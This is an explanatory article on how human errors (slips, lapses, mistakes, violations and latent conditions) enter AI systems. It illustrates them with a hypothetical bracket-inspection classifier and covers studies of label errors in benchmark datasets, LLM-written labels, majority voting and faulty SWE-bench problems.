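# Human Error and the Reliability of AI Systems

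## How people's errors enter an AI system

In the study of safety, human error means an action or omission that departs from what the person intended or what the task required, without intent to harm. Psychologists and engineers have studied it since the Second World War, mostly in settings such as cockpits, power stations and hospitals. People also have many opportunities to make errors with an artificial intelligence (AI) system, many of them before anyone uses it. People decide what the system should detect or produce, prepare the examples it learns from, choose how to test it, and monitor it in use. An error in an early step can stay in the system long after the person who made it has moved on.

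### A classifier and the people around it

A hypothetical factory casts metal brackets and wants to use a camera to pick out the faulty ones. The software is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, here "sound" and "faulty". It learns from 10,000 photos labelled by people, rather than from written rules for telling a crack from a scratch. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. If the labels are wrong in some consistent way, training pushes the classifier towards the same wrong answers.

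A quality engineer defining the categories copies a rule from the standard for an older, thicker bracket that cracks shorter than 5 mm count as surface marks. Such cracks are dangerous on the new bracket, but the labellers follow the rule and label them all "sound". Late in the afternoon, one labeller presses the key for "faulty" when he means "sound", which affects a single good bracket and has almost no further effect. A tester sets photos aside to measure the classifier's accuracy. She means to delete any that are also in the training data, but she takes a phone call and forgets, so the accuracy she reports is too high.

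The engineer who configures training shrinks every photo so that a run finishes overnight. He doesn't realise that many cracks are now thinner than one pixel, so the classifier can't learn to find them. An operator on the factory floor has orders to inspect every flagged bracket by hand before releasing or scrapping it. As the queue grows on an understaffed shift, he starts releasing brackets without inspecting them, and some that the classifier rightly flagged go out to customers. His supervisor sees fewer rejects and concludes that the casting has improved, so the problem continues for another month.

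### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Much of the vocabulary for sorting these errors comes from the British psychologist James Reason. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) lists slips, lapses, mistakes and procedural violations among the unsafe acts people commit, and HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives working definitions of all four.

A slip is an action that doesn't go as planned, like the labeller's wrong key. A lapse is a forgotten step, like the tester's duplicates. Both tend to happen in familiar work that needs little concentration. A mistake is a wrong plan carried out correctly. NOPSEMA's *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore energy regulator, divides mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based ones. The 5 mm rule is a rule-based mistake, because a rule that was good for one bracket was applied to another. Shrinking the photos is a knowledge-based mistake,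 because the engineer didn't fully understand what the change would do. The operator who skips inspections commits a violation, because he knows the procedure and departs from it on purpose to keep the line moving.

HSE uses "error" only for unintended acts and "human failure" for both errors and violations. The wider definition of human error at the start of this section also includes violations like the operator's, because he meant no harm.

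Sorting errors by type is useful because each type has a different remedy. HSE holds that training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, but better design can make them rarer and easier to recover from. For the labeller, that might mean two keys set far apart and an undo button. Training based on good procedures does help prevent mistakes. With a violation, the first step is to find out why people break the rule, and in the factory the reason is probably that one man can't inspect that many brackets. HSE also warns that real errors often don't fit a single category. An observer couldn't tell whether the supervisor misjudged what the falling reject count meant or forgot to check the inspection log.

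### Active errors and latent conditions

The four types describe what went wrong in the person's action. Errors can also be classified by when their harm appears. An active error is made by the person at the controls and has an immediate effect. A latent condition is a weakness left by an earlier decision about design, data, staffing or configuration, and it does harm only when other events expose it. In the factory, only the operator's skipped inspections are clearly active errors. The 5 mm rule, the shrunken photos and the inflated test score do no harm until a cracked bracket comes down the line.

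Reason pictures a system's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Alarms, people and procedures each form a slice, with holes that open, close and move. An accident usually happens only when holes in many slices line up for a moment. Some latent conditions create lasting holes, such as a test that cannot detect a missed crack. Others, such as fatigue or understaffing, make the people at the controls more likely to err. Reason adds that the decisions behind latent conditions need not be mistakes at the time. One inspector per line may be enough while the classifier flags one bracket in a hundred, but far too few once it flags one in ten.

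He also argues that latent conditions are the better target for prevention, because the exact form of an active error is hard to foresee, whereas someone can find and repair a latent condition before it does harm. This argument suits AI systems well because much of the work on them happens before use. But the cheese picture needs care here, because it is most reassuring when the holes in different slices are unrelated, and in the factory they are related. If the tester's photos were labelled under the 5 mm rule, the test has the same hole as the labelling. Safety engineers call this dependence, meaning that one failure makes another, such as a checker's, more likely.

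### Why one wrong instruction outweighs many slips

Systematic errors lean the same way, so they don't cancel out as random errors partly do. Two hypothetical labelling teams illustrate how much this matters. Each produces exactly 200 wrong labels on the 10,000 training photos, 200 of which show cracks under 5 mm.

The first team has the correct instruction but presses the wrong key on 2% of photos at random. Its 200 errors are spread over the whole collection, so only about four fall on photos with short cracks. The other 196 or so photos with short cracks are labelled correctly, so the classifier can still learn that short cracks mean "faulty". The second team always presses the key it intends but follows the 5 mm rule. All 200 of its errors fall on photos with short cracks, so the classifier learns to pass every one.

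The usual check on labelling is to have three people label each photo and take the majority. With independent slips at a rate of 0.02, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012,

which leaves about 12 wrong labels in 10,000. The second team gains nothing, since three people who follow the same wrong instruction agree with each other perfectly.

| | Random slips | Wrong instruction |
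| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong labels in 10,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong labels on the 200 short-crack photos | about 4 | 200 |
| Wrong labels left after a three-person vote | about 12 | 200 |

Testing can make the problem worse. If the test photos have the same mix of brackets and their labels also follow the 5 mm rule, a classifier that catches every short crack loses 2% of its score because the test counts those correct answers as wrong. One that misses every short crack can score 100%, so an engineer who chooses by score would pick the more dangerous classifier.

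None of this makes slips harmless or even reliably random. HSE stresses that human failure is not random, and the history of the field begins with slips that leaned one way. Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021), in *State of science*, a review of research on human error, retell the case of the Boeing B-17, a wartime bomber with too many crash landings. Alphonse Chapanis, who in 1942 became the first psychologist at the US Army Air Force's medical laboratory, studied its controls and found that the switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and sat side by side. Busy pilots about to land retracted the gear when they meant to move the flaps. Chapanis put a small rubber wheel on one lever and a wedge on the other. A labelling screen on which "sound" is the preselected answer could cause the same sort of trouble, because every hurried click would then fall on the side of passing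 the part. (How often labels are wrong in real datasets is a matter for measurement, which the next section takes up.)

### Reliability and error rates

The reliability of a system is the probability that it does what its users require, under stated conditions, for a stated time. Human reliability is the corresponding probability for a person and a task. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the family of methods that identify possible errors in a task and estimate how likely they are. Its basic quantity is the human error probability (HEP), the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for that error. If a reviewer rechecks 2,000 labels and finds 30 slips, then

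HEP = 30 / 2,000 = 0.015,

and the labeller's reliability on this task is 0.985 per photo. That sounds high, but over a batch of 100 photos the chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 78%, if the slips are independent.

A performance shaping factor (PSF) is a condition that raises or lowers the HEP, such as time pressure, training or the quality of an interface. HSE calls it a performance influencing factor. If the late shift, which works under a tighter quota, makes 45 slips in 1,500 photos, its HEP is 0.03, twice the earlier figure. The quota may be the reason, or the late shift may get blurrier photos, and we can't tell which from the two counts alone.

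The human error probability (HEP) also depends on the reviewer's standard. A reviewer who applies the 5 mm rule will mark every short crack labelled "sound" as correct, so the HEP will not count the most damaging error in the factory. HSE identifies a related problem in risk assessments that give precise probabilities of human failure, usually very low ones, without recording the assumptions or data behind them.

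### Whether "human error" explains anything

Researchers disagree about whether the term "human error" should be so central. Reason describes two approaches. Those who take the person approach look for the cause of an accident in the forgetfulness, carelessness or recklessness of whoever was closest to it, and respond with discipline, retraining and more procedures. Those who take the system approach assume that people will err even in the best organisations, treat errors as consequences of upstream conditions, and ask why the defences failed. Reason mainly objects that the person approach isolates the act from its surroundings. He argues that the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people, so replacing the person leaves those circumstances unchanged.

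In *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker contrasts an "old view", in which unreliable people threaten a basically safe system, with a "new view", in which error is a symptom of deeper trouble in the system. His main case is ValuJet flight 592, which crashed after take-off from Miami when oxygen generators in its hold caught fire. Employees of a maintenance contractor had sent the generators off without safety caps, and prosecutors charged them. Dekker draws on the journalist William Langewiesche's account of the work, which took 72 workers 910 hours. Their work card asked for caps on generators that had not been "expended", meaning used up, but the generators they were removing were "expired", meaning past their approved life, and the two words are easy to confuse. Many of the workers were Spanish speakers working from English instructions, and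 there were no caps to be found in Miami. Dekker argues that saying the workers forgot the caps explains very little of what happened.

Dekker also objects to counting errors. People use "error" to mean the cause of a failure, the failure itself, or a departure from some standard, and the count depends on which meaning they choose. When a cracked bracket from the factory reaches a customer, an investigator could record one error (the operator's), four or five, or none by the operator if his schedule left him no time to inspect anything. Dekker calls such counts arbitrary and ultimately meaningless, and he thinks the categories in error databases are mostly judgments of people under technical names.

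Read and colleagues share much of this criticism and want the field to analyse whole systems, but they also see value in the older work. Lists of error types have helped investigators learn from near misses and helped designers build better interfaces and equipment that tolerates errors. Calling an act an error rather than a deliberate breach may even reduce unjust blame. HSE wants companies to identify likely errors in advance, and it wants investigators to keep investigating when they reach "operator error". Reason also uses a count to argue against blame, citing a finding that people judged some 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance blameless.

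Dekker's objection to counting seems right for some of the work behind an AI system and too strong for the rest. Labelling is a repeated task with a countable number of opportunities for error, and competent reviewers can often agree on the right answer, so an HEP for slips is meaningful. The 5 mm rule was chosen only once, so an error rate for that choice has no obvious denominator, and calling the choice an error doesn't explain why the old standard was the one on the desk. Even for labelling, the HEP measures only how often people slip, and someone still has to examine the keyboard to learn why.

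### Why no sound figure exists for AI failures

Read and colleagues report common claims that human error causes 50–90% of accidents in other industries, depending on the field. Such figures should be treated with caution. The US road safety agency assigned 94% of crashes to the driver, and others turned this into the claim that human error causes 94% of serious accidents. For AI, the share could be almost any figure, depending on how human error is defined. People choose the data, tests and uses of every system, so under a broad definition, human error contributes to nearly every failure. The share is much lower if only the last person to touch the system counts.

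Public incident records can't show how often people's errors enter AI systems. The main public source is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of harms and near misses that held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. The public and experts submit the reports, and MIT, which runs a tracker based on the database, states that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, adds that the database depends on journalism and so contains too many attention-grabbing cases. Small errors, such as a mislabelled bracket, would rarely make the news.

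Hoffmann sorted a random sample of 200 incidents by the mechanism behind the harm and linked 89 of them to "AI failure", meaning errors, malfunctions or bias in the system's output. The other 111 include deliberate misuse and systems built to do harm, so they can't all be counted as human error. Human error may also have contributed to the 89, because the category is based on what the system did, whatever the underlying cause, which could be a bad instruction to labellers. Several mechanisms can also apply to one incident.

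An incident can have several causes, as in a case that Hoffmann classifies as a failure of human oversight. ETS, whose English test immigrants to Britain could take for their visas, used voice recognition software to catch people who sat the test for others. Over three years the software flagged 97% of recordings. Two members of staff had to agree before a result became invalid, and reviewers still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The government then cancelled visas and began deportations. The software plainly failed, but so did the reviewers and whoever could have noticed that a 97% cheating rate was absurd. A table that allows only one cause per incident would leave out some of these failures.

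MIT's tracker automates some of this work by using a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, to read each report and assign the categories. About half of the incidents are tagged "intentional", and only 2% are tagged as pre-deployment. The 2% figure is little guide to how many errors were made before release, because news reports seldom describe how a company labelled its data, and the model can only classify what the reports contain.

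MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of how far to trust such classifications. Two experts independently rated ten incidents on five scales and then settled their differences, and the researchers compared eight language models' ratings with the agreed answers. On a measure where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' first ratings reached 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act. Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the AI Act scale. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or beat the experts' level of agreement on all five scales, but this was on the same ten incidents that had guided the rewriting. The experts agreed only loosely with each other, so matching them is a modest achievement. None of the five scales measures human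 error, which would probably be harder to judge from a news story than severity.

Even with better classification, the database's counts could not yield a human error probability (HEP). The database collects harms and near misses, but no one records the labelling jobs, training runs and shifts that ended without trouble, which the denominator must include.

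## Wrong labels in ten widely used datasets

Labelled datasets are one of the few parts of an AI system where researchers can measure how often people make mistakes. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) made the first systematic count of these errors across many datasets. They estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in ten public datasets that researchers had long used to compare image, text and sound classifiers.

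The study focused on test sets, which researchers keep out of training and use to measure accuracy. Three of the datasets had no official test set, so the study covered the whole collection. A wrong label in a test set distorts the score but doesn't change the model. The models in the study are long out of date, but people still collect labels in much the same ways.

### Where the labels came from

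Paid labellers produced only some of these labels. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Census Bureau employees and high-school students copied digits onto forms, and the label is the digit they were supposed to copy. Anyone who wrote a 4 instead of a 9 created a wrong label before a labeller was involved. QuickDraw contains doodles from an online game, each labelled with the object the player was told to draw. In IMDB and Amazon Reviews, each review is labelled with the score its writer gave the film or product.

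ImageNet's creators searched the web for pictures of 1,000 kinds of object. They then paid workers to say whether each picture contained the object, regardless of what else was in it. A photo of a laptop on a desk could therefore be labelled "desk", although the usual accuracy test accepts only one answer per picture. The list of categories also had two entries called "crane" and two called "maillot", a kind of swimsuit. These were latent conditions in the sense of the previous section, because a worker who followed the instructions could still approve a label that made the test mark a correct answer wrong.

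### Finding suspects with confident learning

The ten datasets hold more than 60 million items, far too many to check by hand, so Northcutt and his co-authors used a program to pick out labels that might be wrong. It followed the method in *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019), which compares each label with a classifier's predictions. A hypothetical set of 1,000 photos, 600 labelled "dog" and 400 labelled "fox", illustrates the steps.

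The first step is to get a predicted probability of "dog" and "fox" for every photo from a classifier that did not train on that photo, because a classifier trained on a wrong label may have memorised it. These are called out-of-sample probabilities. One way to get them is to split the photos into four parts, train on three, predict the fourth, and repeat until every part has been predicted.

The next step is to set a threshold for each category, equal to the average probability the classifier gives that category on photos carrying its label. Suppose the thresholds are 0.8 for "dog" and 0.6 for "fox". A photo labelled "fox" to which the classifier gives a 0.85 probability of "dog" clears the "dog" threshold, so it counts as "labelled fox, probably dog". A photo with 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "fox" clears neither threshold and is not counted. If a photo clears several thresholds, it is counted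 under the most probable of those categories. Separate thresholds correct for a classifier that tends to give higher probabilities to "dog" than to "fox".

Suppose the method counts 450 probable dogs and 50 probable foxes among the photos labelled "dog", and 40 probable dogs and 280 probable foxes among those labelled "fox". These counts leave out some photos, so the method scales them up to the full 600 photos labelled "dog" and 400 labelled "fox", then divides by 1,000. The result estimates the joint distribution of given and true labels, meaning the share of photos with each combination of the two.

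| Given label | True label "dog" | True label "fox" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "dog" | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| "fox" | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, holds the labels that are probably right. The estimated error fraction is what remains:

1 − (0.54 + 0.35) = 0.11,

or 110 photos. To decide which 110, the method ranks every photo by its margin, the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other. The photo labelled "fox" with 0.85 for "dog" has a margin of 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70, which puts it near the top of the list of suspects.

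Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true category. Under this assumption, a photo of a tiger is more likely to be mislabeled "cheetah" than "CD player", but the chance of each error is the same for every tiger photo. The factory's 5 mm rule breaks this assumption because it affects only the faulty brackets with short cracks. A classifier trained on those labels would reproduce the rule's errors, so confident learning would not flag them.

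### The check by five people

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller sent the suspected errors to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Five workers separately reviewed each item, shown next to typical examples of its given category and of the category the classifier predicted. They could choose the given label, the predicted label, both or neither. The researchers kept the given label if at least three of the five chose it, and otherwise recorded an error. For QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, they checked a sample of the suspected errors and used it to estimate the total. In QuickDraw, workers confirmed 1,870 of 2,500 suspected errors, which implies about 5.1 million errors among 50 million drawings. The human checking cost $1,623.29.

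On average across the datasets, the workers confirmed 51% of the suspects.

| Dataset | Contents | Items | Suspects confirmed | Error rate | Errors with one agreed replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10,000 | 15% | 0.15% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photos, 10 categories | 10,000 | 20% | 0.54% | 33% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photos, 100 categories | 10,000 | 26% | 5.85% | 54% |
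| Caltech-256 | photos, 256 categories | 29,780 | 19% | 1.54% | 48% |
| ImageNet | photos, 1,000 categories | 50,000 | 54% | 5.83% | 49% |
| QuickDraw | doodles | 50,426,266 | 75% | 10.12% | 56% |
| 20 Newsgroups | forum posts | 7,532 | 88% | 1.09% | 27% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 25,000 | 55% | 2.90% | 24% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 9,996,437 | 73% | 3.90% | 41% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 20,371 | 90% | 1.35% | not recorded |

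The 3.3% figure is the plain average of the ten error rates, so the tiny MNIST dataset counts as much as QuickDraw. It is a lower bound because the workers checked only the items the program flagged, so it excludes any wrong labels the program missed. There were many false alarms because the program tended to flag correct labels on unusual items, such as a picture of a runway taken from inside an aeroplane.

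### Wrong labels and disputed ones

The last column of the table shows why an "error" in this study is not always a wrong label. ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as its test set, had 2,916 confirmed errors. For 1,428 of them, most workers chose the suggested label. For 597, most saw both the labeled object and the suggested one in the picture, and for 293, most saw neither. The remaining 598 had no majority answer.

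If a label error is a label that competent reviewers agree is wrong, only the 1,428 and the 293 clearly qualify. Together they make up 1,721 pictures, or 3.4% of the set rather than 5.8%. Where both labels fit, the given label is true, and the fault is that the test accepts only one answer. In IMDB, workers could not agree on 552 of the 725 errors. Any stranger may find it hard to tell whether a lukewarm review is positive or negative, even though its writer gave the score they intended.

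Disagreement of this kind can be information about the item. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses a collection in which 100 people judged each pair of sentences, for example on whether the second follows from the first. Kohli describes people's disagreement on such items as systematic rather than noise. If 60 people read a sentence one way and 40 reasonably read it another, a single label leaves out the second reading, and an error rate based on that label counts those 40 people as mistaken.

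The count also depends on how long reviewers spend on each picture. In a second check, the three authors and an experienced labeller reviewed 1,934 ImageNet pictures without knowing which ones the program had flagged. They spent an average of 67 seconds on each, compared with five for the crowd workers, and looked up unfamiliar categories. They still disagreed at first on 23% of the pictures and settled those by discussion.

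They found fault with 16% of the pictures that the program had not flagged, and estimated from this that nearly 20% of the whole set had label errors. But in 91 of those 160 pictures, both labels fitted. The estimate falls to roughly 10% if it includes only the unflagged pictures whose given label the reviewers rejected and the flagged pictures whose given label the crowd workers rejected. ImageNet's error rate could therefore be 3%, 6%, 10% or 20%, depending on who checks the labels, how long they spend and what counts as an error.

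The crowd workers also made mistakes. One picture was labeled "tick", the program suggested "scorpion", and the workers agreed with the program. The animal was a camel spider, which is neither. The screen showed them two names and examples of each, so the most likely mistake was the same for all five workers. Compared with the slower reviewers, the crowd workers chose the suggested label too often and "neither" too rarely.

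### What the errors did to model rankings

Researchers use these test sets mainly to decide which model is better. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 pre-trained ImageNet models and found that correcting or removing the faulty labels left the overall ranking essentially unchanged, because so few labels were wrong.

The results were very different on the 1,428 images with one agreed replacement label. NASNet-large, a big model, ranked first of 34 models on these images by the original labels but 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first.

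| Model | Matches the original, wrong label | Matches the corrected label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NASNet-large | 19.6% | 66.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 13.5% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 82.4% |

A model can repeat a labeller's error on a picture it has never seen if people made the same error in the training data. Confident learning suggests, for instance, that 645 pictures of missiles in ImageNet carry the broader label "projectile". A model trained on such labels can learn to call new missiles projectiles, and its answers count as correct if the test labels contain the same error. Random errors have no pattern that a model could apply to new pictures.

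Northcutt and his co-authors offer two main explanations for why the larger models reproduced the label errors more. Larger models can fit finer patterns, including patterns in people's errors that a small model may be unable to represent. Designers had also spent years choosing models by their scores on the same flawed labels, which would favour designs that reproduce the errors. They could not separate the two effects.

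Model size is probably not the whole explanation. Two versions of ResNet-50 from different software libraries share the same design, but they ranked 2nd and 28th on the corrected labels. SqueezeNet, which is far smaller than ResNet-18, ranked near the bottom. A ResNet-50 also proposed the suspected errors and the replacement labels, which may have favoured similar models. The study found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, but on only 18 pictures, of which VGG-11 got 12 right and the larger VGG-19 got seven.

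To simulate a noisier dataset, the researchers removed correctly labelled pictures at random, which raises the share of originally mislabelled ones. They report that ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 on corrected labels when this share rises from 2.9% to about 9%. That figure seems inconsistent with the table above. ResNet-18 leads by about nine points on the mislabelled pictures, so at a share of 9% its lead there could offset a deficit of less than one point on the rest. ResNet-50 usually beats it on ImageNet by about six points, which would put the crossover nearer 40%. The accuracies do imply that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 at some higher error rate, and an engineer who saw only the original labels would then keep choosing ResNet-50 even though it performed worse.

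### What wrong labels do to a model in training

Wrong labels in the training data change the model itself, and how much depends on how the errors are spread among the wrong answers. Suppose a question has twelve possible answers and 20% of the labels are wrong. If the errors are random, the right answer keeps 80% of the labels for a given kind of item, and each of the eleven wrong answers gets under 2%. If every error goes to the same wrong answer, that answer gets 20%. With unlimited data, the right answer would stay the most common until the error rate passed 92% in the random case, but only 50% in the other. Real datasets are limited, so some kinds of item will have mostly wrong labels by chance at error rates well below these, and at lower rates still when the errors all go to the same answer.

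Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested both cases with Laya, a model that picks one of several listed options, such as the department that should handle a customer's message. They fine-tuned Laya (trained the existing model further) on 2,818 examples and tested it on 1,065 others with untouched labels. It scored 86.9% when trained on the original labels.

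Random errors in 10% of the training labels lowered the model's score by 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Random errors in 20% of the labels lowered it by 3.4 points, and in 40% by 8.7. When Khan and Misri instead changed 20% of the labels to the option the model was already most likely to confuse with the right one, the score fell by 7.4 points, more than twice the drop from random errors at the same rate. A simpler classifier based on word patterns lost 19.5 points with 40% random errors and 35.1 with 40% confusable errors. Each Laya figure comes from a single training run on artificial messages. Khan and Misri also used the test items to decide which options were confusable, so the gap between the two kinds of error may be somewhat overstated.

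When there are only two labels, a wrong label is always the opposite of the right one. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reversed the positive and negative labels on some of the customer reviews used for fine-tuning. The accuracy of Qwen2, a small language model, fell from 94.4% to 90.7% with 20% of labels reversed, 81.6% with 30%, and 57.7% with 40%, which is close to guessing. The larger Llama-2 still scored 85.1% with 40% reversed. Typing errors in the reviews barely affected accuracy.

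Consistent errors can also be harder for a model to reject than scattered ones, even when both are equally common. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The largest model in his main test assigned the correct solution 59% of the probability when the wrong solutions were random, but 48.8% when they all followed one false rule, where 50% would mean no preference. Smaller models showed no preference in either case. With one false rule of a different design, however, the correct solution was still more probable. The result is suggestive, but it is far from showing how a large commercial model treats false statements.

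The evidence on larger models is less clear. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on data that was 10% incorrect sharply lowered its performance and safety compared with the original model, and that subtle errors were especially harmful. Khan and Misri found no detectable harm from 10% random errors. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a subtle error in a written answer is probably closer to a plausible false rule than to a random flip. Language models also pick up factual errors from the text used in their first round of training. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), later training reduces some of these, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. None of these experiments used a leading model of 2026, so the effects may differ in size for those models.

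### Labels written by language models

Many teams now use a large language model to write the labels. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) reviews studies reporting that language models can match or beat crowd workers on fairly objective tasks, such as finding the names of people and places in a text. The models don't get tired or press the wrong key. But a person still writes the instructions and chooses the categories, and the model applies any flaw in them to every item.

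Their errors also tend to be systematic. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives the examples of a model that always scores texts higher than people do and one that keeps misclassifying the same topics. Khan and Misri found hints of this in their own data. A second language model disagreed with 3.5% of their test labels. In 16 of the 33 disagreements on multiple-choice questions, it picked the option they had used for their more harmful kind of error. No person had labelled the messages, so it is unclear which model was wrong.

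A model trained on such labels can inherit the errors. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a smaller model to find names in text, using a language model's labels, and compared the errors of the two. When the smaller model missed a name, the language model had also made an error at that place 79% of the time. The figure was 81% for names with the wrong boundaries, but only 55% for names of the wrong type. Some of this overlap may arise because certain names are hard for any model, so these percentages are an upper limit on the share of the smaller model's errors that it learned from bad labels.

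Training a different kind of model doesn't seem to help much. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) used language models to label Bengali social media posts, and they overused a fallback category. Every kind of model trained on those labels, small or large, scored well where the fallback category dominated and failed on the categories that people had identified.

Average accuracy can hide this kind of bias, as happened with the factory's 5 mm rule. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) therefore recommends measuring a language model's error rate separately for each category, on a sample with trusted labels, before using the model to label data. This would catch the Bengali problem, but not errors that are also present in the trusted labels.

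### How far a majority vote helps

Real labellers make independent slips and follow shared wrong instructions at the same time, so a majority vote corrects only some of their errors. Suppose that three people choose between two labels and that each is wrong on 10% of items. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8% of items.

Now suppose that half of each person's errors come from a confusing instruction that misleads all three on the same 5% of items. The majority is wrong on every one of those. On the other 95% of items, each person errs independently at a rate of 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.0526, which keeps the individual error rate at 10%. The majority is then wrong on

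0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.0526² × 0.9474 + 0.0526³) ≈ 0.058,

or about 5.8% of items, twice as many as before.

| Labellers per item | Wrong majorities, independent errors | Wrong majorities, half the errors shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |

Hiring more labellers removes almost all of the independent errors, but the total cannot fall below the 5% of items that everyone gets wrong. Agreement also becomes misleading, because with the shared instruction all three labellers agree on a wrong answer for one item in 20, compared with one in 1,000 when errors are independent. A manager who sends only disputed items to an expert would miss nearly all of the errors the instruction caused.

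AudioSet, one of the ten datasets, already decided labels by majority vote among three labellers, and its creators still found errors in spot checks. They attributed these partly to confusing labels and partly to faint sounds that only some people hear. More labellers would help more with the faint sounds than with the confusing labels.

Language models can share many of their errors. Kohli had nine models from seven model families judge 1,000 of the sentence pairs, and counted the majority answer of the 100 people as correct. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel's majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Kohli estimated that the nine votes held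 about as much information as two independent votes. People also disagree on many of these pairs, so some of the 51 may be matters of interpretation.

A vote can be less accurate than its best voter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Taking a vote over one model's answers to several wordings of the same question has a similar limit, because consistent labels can still be wrong. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), a vote over ten wordings raised a measure of the labels' consistency to 0.95.

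*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) deals with scientific measurements that software extracts from published papers. It concludes more generally that comparing independent sources can correct a random error, but no purely statistical check can tell a systematic error from the truth once most of the sources share it. Finding such an error takes knowledge from outside the data, such as a law of physics that the value would break or a record of where each value came from. For the brackets, that would mean a strength test on a few parts with short cracks, or a note on the labelling instruction that the 5 mm limit came from the standard for an older part.

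## Expert-checked benchmarks that turned out to be faulty

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. Its tests and answer keys are used like the labels in a classifier's test set, so an error in them can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. The benchmarks in this section relied on professional programmers or mathematicians rather than crowd workers who spend five seconds on each picture. Later audits found faults in at least 16% of the problems in one benchmark, about 30% in another and 42% in a third.

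### How developers screened SWE-bench

SWE-bench, released in 2023, measures whether an AI system can repair real software. Each problem starts from an issue, a user's report of a fault or missing feature, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The system receives the issue and the project's code as it stood before the original repair, and must change the code to resolve the issue. A program then runs two groups of tests that the system never sees. The tests in one group failed before the original repair and passed after it. Those in the other group passed both before and after, so they show whether the new code has broken anything else. The new code must pass every test.

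In 2024, OpenAI found that some of these problems were nearly impossible. In one, a user complains that a function ignores its "copy" option. A solution passes the hidden test only if it produces a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had settled on in a discussion the system can't read.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company then screened the benchmark with its creators. It recruited 93 developers experienced in Python to review 1,699 randomly chosen problems. Each developer first had to pass a test built from 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. Three developers reviewed each problem separately. They judged whether the issue was too vague to be fair and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. They scored each fault from 0 to 3, and a 2 or 3 meant that the problem should be removed. They also estimated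 how long the issue would take to fix and could report any other serious fault.

When reviewers disagreed, OpenAI used the most severe of the three scores, so one reviewer's objection was enough to remove a problem. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% overall. The company accepted that this rule would remove some good problems. It chose 500 of the remaining problems and named the set SWE-bench Verified.

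### What the 2026 audit found

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults in the tests, the description or both.

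In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that wasn't in the description. One repair had fixed three issues in a mathematical function, but the benchmark described only one of them and tested all three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

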